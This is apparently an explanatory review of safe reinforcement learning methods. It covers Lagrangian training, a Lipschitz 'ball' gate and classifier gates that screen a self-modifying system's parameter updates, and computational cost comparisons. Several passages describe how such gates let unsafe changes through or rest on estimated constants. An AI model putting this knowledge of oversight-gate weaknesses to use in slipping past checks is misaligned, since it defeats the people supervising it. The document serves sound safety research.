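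PPO-LTL lets a designer express rules about the order of events, which a simple cost for each state can't capture. A shield built from the same rule would block a violation, whereas PPO-LTL only penalizes it. The paper's theorem shows that, averaged over training, the policy and the multiplier come close to a stationary point, where small changes bring no further improvement, but it doesn't show that the final policy obeys the rules.

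In a driving simulator, the stricter of two versions of PPO-LTL had a collision rate of 0.143, compared with 0.233 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.262 for ordinary PPO. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the result comes from three seeds with a standard deviation of 0.11. This version's average cost was 0.25, well over its limit of 0.02. In a simpler navigation task, the two versions hit walls slightly more often (4.3 and 4.7 percent) than ordinary PPO (3.7 percent).

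### The Lipschitz ball gate

Scrivens considers a system that repeatedly proposes changes to its own parameters and needs a gate to decide which to accept. His gate starts from parameters θ₀ that are safe in a fixed set of scenarios, and uses two numbers:

- The safety margin m is the smallest distance between the robot's path and any obstacle, over all the scenarios.
- The Lipschitz constant L is a bound on how far the path can shift per unit of change in the parameters.

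The gate accepts new parameters θ if

‖θ − θ₀‖ < r, where r = m/L

The accepted parameters form a ball of radius r around θ₀. This check is sound because, within the ball, the path shifts by at most L · ‖θ − θ₀‖, which is less than L · m/L = m. The original path was at least m away from every obstacle, so the new path can't touch any of them.

The main experiment in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) uses a network with 240 parameters to steer a simulated robot around three round obstacles. The margin is 0.326 and L is 44.57, so the radius is 0.326/44.57 = 0.0073. The radius limits the combined change in all 240 parameters, not the change in each one. The guarantee covers only the 100 pairs of start and target positions used to measure the margin.

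The same idea works for a limit on expected cost. The delivery robot's expected cost is 4p, where p is the probability of taking the short route, so L is 4. At p = 0.2 the cost is 0.8, which leaves a margin of 0.2 under the limit of 1. The radius is 0.2/4 = 0.05, so the gate accepts any p between 0.15 and 0.25. At the best policy, p = 0.25, the margin is zero, so the gate accepts no updates. Multiplier training pushes the policy towards this limit. Training against a stricter limit would leave some room for updates but would sacrifice some reward.

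### A theorem about classifier gates

Scrivens contrasts the ball with gates that use a classifier to predict whether a proposal is safe. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the nth proposal if it is unsafe, and tₙ the probability that it accepts the proposal if it is safe. A good gate, in his framework, meets two "dual conditions":

sum of δₙ over all n is finite

sum of tₙ over all n is infinite

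The first condition keeps the expected number of unsafe changes bounded, however long the system runs. The second rules out a gate that eventually stops accepting any changes. "Dual" refers to these two conditions, which are unrelated to the dual function or the Lagrange multiplier.

The theorem says that a classifier can't meet both conditions if safe and unsafe proposals overlap and δₙ shrinks at least as fast as c/nᵖ, with p above 1. The proof writes tₙ as a sum over the unsafe proposals that the gate accepts, weighting each by how much more common it is among safe proposals. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on sums of products, then gives

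tₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β

where β is less than 1, and C is larger the more the two kinds of proposal differ. Substituting c/nᵖ for δₙ makes tₙ at most a constant divided by n^(pβ). The sum of these terms is finite if pβ is above 1, and the theorem's assumptions allow a choice of β that ensures this.

Suppose δₙ = 0.01/n², β = 0.75 and C = 2. Then tₙ is at most about 0.063/n^1.5. Summing over all n, the expected number of proposals the gate accepts is at most 0.17, even if every proposal is safe.

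The theorem doesn't cover error rates that shrink more slowly, such as 1/(n ln² n), and Scrivens acknowledges that a classifier may then meet both conditions. He proves a separate limit for finite runs. If the classifier's scores for safe and unsafe proposals follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, and the δₙ add up to 1 over a million proposals, the tₙ add up to at most about 87.

The weak point of the contrast between classifiers and proofs is the overlap assumption, that any region containing safe proposals also contains unsafe ones. This is plausible if the classifier uses only a few summary features of a network. It is false for the raw parameters whenever the ball gate works, because the ball then contains safe proposals and no unsafe ones. The ball is itself a yes-or-no rule on the parameters, so a classifier with access to them could in principle learn it. Scrivens tested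 18 classifier gates, including some that used all 240 parameters, and all of them let unsafe changes through, but the theorem doesn't explain why the gates that used raw parameters failed.

The second condition counts safe changes even if they don't improve the system. A single ball gate can accept safe changes forever while keeping the network within 0.0073 of where it started.

### The comparison over 200 updates

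Scrivens also compared the ball with three gates named after safe reinforcement learning methods. Each judged 200 random changes to a 240-parameter network, first with short simulated trials (partial rollouts) and then with full access to the oracle that defines safety. The table shows the sums of the false-accept rates δₙ and the true-accept rates tₙ.

| Gate | False accepts, partial rollouts | False accepts, full oracle access | True accepts, partial rollouts | True accepts, full oracle access |
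|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO-style | 17 | 0 | 49 | 37 |
| Lyapunov-style | 34 | 52 | 108 | 37 |
| Safety shield | 54 | 0 | 146 | 78 |
| Lipschitz ball, same update size | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of these gates uses a Lagrange multiplier, so the comparison doesn't show how PPO-Lagrangian would perform. The "CPO-style" gate judges each change from five trials of 100 steps and, despite its name, doesn't train a policy with CPO. The CPO-style and shield gates made no false accepts with full access because, as Scrivens notes, they were then effectively running the oracle.

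The ball also made no false accepts, but only because it accepted nothing. Each update added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of the 240 parameters, so the update's length was about 0.01 × √240 = 0.155, which is 21 times the radius of 0.0073 from the main experiment.

In a separate run with noise of 0.00033, about 30 times smaller, the ball gate did accept changes. Each update was about 0.005 long, and the gate accepted all 500. All 500 were safe, however, so a gate that accepted everything would have done equally well. Scrivens reports no results for the other gates at this update size. The experiments therefore don't show that the ball gate separates safe from unsafe changes better than the other gates do.

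### Estimated constants and longer runs

The soundness proof requires an L at least as large as the true one. In the main experiment, L was 2.5 times the largest value found in 300 sampled changes, which makes an underestimate less likely but doesn't rule it out. For another network of the same size, Scrivens calculated an analytical bound of 141.1, which gives a radius of about 0.0021. With a radius that small, the gate would have rejected practically all of the 500 updates it accepted. For the largest network with an analytical bound, which has 17,408 parameters, the radius is 0.00003.

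To move further than one radius, the system has to measure the margin and L again at its current parameters and draw a new ball there. On a simulated robot arm, a chain of ten balls raised the average reward by 4.31 with no false accepts. However, "safe" in that test meant only that the average reward stayed above −20.

With physical obstacles added, one of five seeds had 6 false accepts in 400 checks. A sound gate can't have any, so at least one of the proof's assumptions must have failed, and the estimated L is an obvious candidate. In a representative run, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 over the ten balls and the radius from 0.084 to 0.005, because the arm moved closer to the obstacles as its reward rose.

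The largest experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chatbot with 7.6 billion parameters, by training about 1.26 million added parameters for 200 steps. The gate accepted 158 steps and sent the other 42 to a safety oracle, which tested the model on ten adversarial prompts each time and rejected none. When Scrivens repeated the run with 50 prompts, the gate accepted 151 steps, the oracle rejected 20 of the other 49, and the final model counted as unsafe. He presents the experiment as a test of the mechanism, not of the oracle's adequacy, and says that the guarantee depends on estimated constants. Skipping the oracle for the 151 models the gate accepted saved 7,550 prompt evaluations, but it also means the run can't show how many of those models were safe.

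## What each approach costs in computation

Enforcing safety constraints can add computation to each training update, and can also require repeated runs to find good settings, checks on actions while the agent is in use, and proofs about whole policies. A Lagrange multiplier adds almost no computation to an update, but choosing its settings can take hundreds of training runs.

### Work added to each update

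On the Ant velocity task, Yu and colleagues measured 23.22 seconds per round of PPO-Lagrangian on one RTX 4090 graphics card, or 3.23 hours for a full run. Their method, SDLA, took 23.58 seconds per round, 1.5 percent more. It includes a numerical search that evaluates a formula 30 times per round. The search adds little time because it needs only the total reward and cost of each episode and never runs the policy network.

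Extra cost critics also add little computing time if a graphics card can run them in parallel. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for ALGD, a replay-based method, with different numbers of cost critics. On PointPush1, going from one to 16 raised the computing time per step from 4.63 to 5.05 milliseconds, or 9 percent.

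A more elaborate policy takes far more computation. ALGD uses a diffusion policy, which starts from a random action and refines it in five passes through a network. Such a policy can give high probability to several separate actions, such as passing an obstacle on either side, whereas the usual policy centres on one. Training a diffusion policy this way requires sampling actions and computing the gradient of an augmented Lagrangian at each. Training took 28.60 seconds with ALGD and 10.48 with SAC-Lagrangian on Safety Gym tasks, and 67.37 and 23.88 seconds respectively on velocity tasks. Cheng and colleagues don't state how much training these times cover, so only the ratios, 2.7 and 2.8, are useful.

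ALGD's testing time is described as comparable to that of other methods, but on Safety Gym tasks it was 1.7 times SAC-Lagrangian's. PPO-Lagrangian had the shortest training time, 7.25 seconds, but it needed many more environment steps than ALGD, which is a serious drawback on a physical robot.

CPO's updates are more complicated because they apply the inverse of the matrix H to the reward and cost gradients. H has one row and one column for each policy parameter, so for a network with 300,000 parameters it would have 90 billion entries. The conjugate gradient method avoids storing H by using only its products with vectors, typically about ten per gradient. CPO then runs a backtracking line search, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a check that the proposed step satisfies the local reward and cost approximations.

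TRPO takes the same kind of step as CPO but without the cost gradient, so its speed gives a rough idea of CPO's. In *Optimize Wider, Not Deeper* (2026), TRPO took between 0.95 and 1.03 times as long as PPO on six simulated robot tasks. *LOCU* (2026), which compares methods for handling several constraints, suggests a likely reason. PPO-style methods repeatedly update the policy and critics on small batches, which can take longer than the conjugate gradient steps. CPO is probably somewhat slower than TRPO because of its extra calculation for the cost gradient. More constraints also add computation. With nine, training time rose for most methods in the LOCU experiments, and it rose most for two that compute a separate direction for each constraint.

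### Repeated runs for tuning

Each training run in the study by Spoor and colleagues used about 23 CPU core-hours and 13.8 gigabytes of memory. All 2,480 runs took about 57,000 core-hours, or 148 days on a 16-core machine. For one task, sweeping 25 fixed multipliers with ten seeds each took about 5,750 core-hours, compared with about 230 for ten runs with an adaptive multiplier.

One sweep covers every cost limit, whereas an adaptive multiplier needs new runs for each limit. At 25 limits, the two would take the same number of core-hours. An engineer with a single limit doesn't need the full sweep. Average cost fell as the fixed multiplier rose, so repeatedly halving the range would locate the right part of the grid after about five values. That would take 1,150 core-hours, still five times as much as the adaptive runs, and noisy results could send the search to the wrong part of the grid.

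Adaptive multipliers also need tuning. Testing each extra step size with ten seeds takes another 230 core-hours. PID control has three constants, and trying five values of each would take 28,750 core-hours for the 125 combinations, five times as many as the fixed sweep. The total of 57,000 core-hours does not include any such search.

Training one policy for many weights can avoid most of these runs. To vary the weight on infrequent control updates relative to stability, Haroon and colleagues trained one agent for two million steps with the weight as an input, instead of training 11 agents for a million steps each. On three simple systems, it came within 1 to 8 percent of the separate agents' results. On a drone with 12 state variables, its longest average interval between updates was only 79 percent of the separately trained agent's. A policy can also take a Lagrange multiplier as an input,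 as in state augmentation.

### Checks while the agent acts

A check on each action has to finish before the next action is due. A robot that acts ten times a second has 100 milliseconds to run its policy, check the action and compute any replacement. A check that misses this deadline is unusable even if the total computation is acceptable.

The override that Haroon and colleagues tested is easily fast enough for this. Each decision needs only a short formula and, if the proposed action fails the check, a few multiplications to find a replacement. Holding actions for longer also reduces the number of checks. At the pendulum agent's average interval of 0.397 seconds, a 50-second episode needs about 126 checks, compared with 1,000 at the shortest interval.

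Most of the computation for a shield built from a model happens before training, when the algorithm solves the game between controller and environment. After that, each check can be a table lookup. But the number of states multiplies with every variable added to the model. The hot-water tank had 602 states, while a model with six variables and 100 values of each would have a trillion.

### Checks on each policy update

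In Scrivens's main experiment, a full safety check, which simulated the robot under the proposed policy, took 410 milliseconds. The Lipschitz ball gate, which only measures how far the parameters have moved, took 0.01 milliseconds. Scrivens reports a 20,476-fold speed-up, although dividing the two figures gives 41,000.

The gate also takes time to set up. Scrivens searched 5,000 random networks for a safe starting policy with a large margin, then tested 300 altered versions of it to estimate the Lipschitz constant. If each of the 5,300 tests took 410 milliseconds, the set-up took 36 minutes. The gate then judged 500 updates, which the full check could have judged in under four minutes.

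A project that already has a safe policy can skip the search. The set-up then takes about two minutes, and the gate saves computation overall after roughly 300 checks. But the gate has to estimate the constant again for every new ball. In one test, each ball covered 50 proposed updates. If every ball needed 300 simulations, checking the 50 updates directly would have taken a sixth of the computation.

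The gate saves more when the full check is slow compared with training. On the 7.6-billion-parameter chatbot, it cut oracle calls from 200 to 42. Scrivens puts the oracle's time at about 21 minutes with the gate and about 100 minutes without it. These figures don't fit the recorded time for the whole run, which was 754 seconds, or less than 13 minutes.

The repeat run, with 50 prompts per call instead of 10, took 3,787 seconds. If everything except the oracle took equally long in both runs, the oracle took about 1.5 seconds per prompt. It would then have taken about 10 minutes with the gate and 50 minutes without it, while everything else, including training, took about two minutes. The gate reduces oracle time by a factor of 4.8 on either estimate.

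### Why exact proofs can take so long

The ball gate's computation per check grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Proving what a network does over a range of inputs is much harder. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. If the active units were known, the network would be a linear function, and a linear program could check the property. But 26 units can have up to 67 million on-off patterns, and 100 units can have more than 10³⁰.

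The proof that the problem is hard shows that a verifier could also solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT puzzle has n true-or-false variables and k clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the task is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. The number of patterns alone doesn't prove that the problem is hard, since a clever method might avoid most of them.

To turn the puzzle into a network, give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. For the clause above, compute

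min(1, x₁ + x₂ + (1 − x₃))

which a ReLU unit can do, because min(1, z) = 1 − ReLU(1 − z). For each variable, also compute

|x − ½| = ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x)

which reaches its maximum of ½ only when x is exactly 0 or 1. The network's output is the sum of all these terms. It can reach k + n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. A verifier that can decide whether the output always stays below k + n/2 can therefore solve the puzzle. The network needs only k + 2n ReLU units, so the translation is quick.

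Exact verification is NP-hard, so no exact method runs in polynomial time on every network unless P = NP. This doesn't mean that verification must take exponential time, or that a given policy is hard to verify.

Scrivens lists the computation needed by tools such as CROWN, which bound a network's outputs over a range of inputs, as polynomial per property. For methods that compute one set of bounds and stop, this is consistent with the NP-hardness of exact verification, because these methods may fail to prove a true property. Interval bound propagation, for example, needs about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. An exact method has to keep splitting the problem until it finds a proof or a counterexample. A designer can set a time limit and still have a sound gate, as long as the gate rejects every policy it can't verify in time.

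### The costs side by side

Core-hours, GPU time and milliseconds on different machines can't be compared directly, so the table is more useful for seeing where each approach uses computation than for ranking the approaches.

| Approach | When the cost arises | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty, 25 weights, ten seeds | Tuning | 5,750 core-hours per task | Calculated from Spoor and colleagues |
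| Adaptive multiplier, one setting, ten seeds | Training | 230 core-hours per task and limit | Calculated from Spoor and colleagues |
| SDLA's multiplier search | Each update | 1.5% more time than PPO-Lagrangian | Yu and colleagues |
| Diffusion policy (ALGD) | Each update | 2.7 to 2.8 times SAC-Lagrangian's training time | Cheng and colleagues |
| Second-order step, measured for TRPO, not CPO | Each update | 0.95 to 1.03 times PPO's training time | *Optimize Wider, Not Deeper* |
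| Override with a backup controller | Each action | One short prediction, about 126 times per 50-second pendulum episode | Calculated from Haroon and colleagues |
| Full simulation of a small policy | Each policy update | 410 ms | Scrivens |
| Lipschitz ball gate, small policy | Set-up, then each policy update | 300 to 5,300 simulations, then 0.01 ms per check | Scrivens |
| Exact proof for a network | Each policy | No general figure, because the problem is NP-hard | The 3-SAT argument above |

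### A budget for one project

Suppose a company needs a controller for 100 delivery robots and is choosing between a multiplier alone, a multiplier with a check on each action, and a multiplier with a proof for each policy. The estimate rests on these assumptions:

- A training run takes 23 core-hours for 35 million steps, as in the study by Spoor and colleagues. The company tries three multiplier settings with ten seeds each.
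- It tests ten finished policies on 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, at the same speed as training.
- An action check takes 0.1 milliseconds and runs in training, in testing and in use. Each robot makes ten decisions a second for eight hours a day, all year.
- The proof covers four state variables, each divided into ten intervals, which gives 10,000 regions. Each region takes one minute on one core. The company issues a new policy every month, and every proof succeeds.

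The times for the action check and the proof are illustrative, not measurements. The budget leaves out the retraining that all three approaches would need for the monthly updates.

| Approach | Training and testing (core-hours) | Checks or proofs in the first year (core-hours) | Total (core-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier alone | 697 | 0 | 697 |
| Multiplier and action check | 726 | 292 | 1,018 |
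| Multiplier and proof | 697 | 2,000 | 2,697 |

The action check would add about 4 percent to training. During deployment, its 292 core-hours are spread over 100 robots, and each check takes a thousandth of the time between decisions. If the company replaced the adaptive multiplier with a sweep of 25 fixed weights, training alone would take 5,750 core-hours, more than twice the total for any option in the table.

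The proof's computing time is the least predictable. With two more state variables, there would be a million regions, and the year's proofs would take 200,000 core-hours. If a proof failed after 167 core-hours and the company responded by training ten new policies and trying to verify one of them, each further attempt would add about 397 core-hours.
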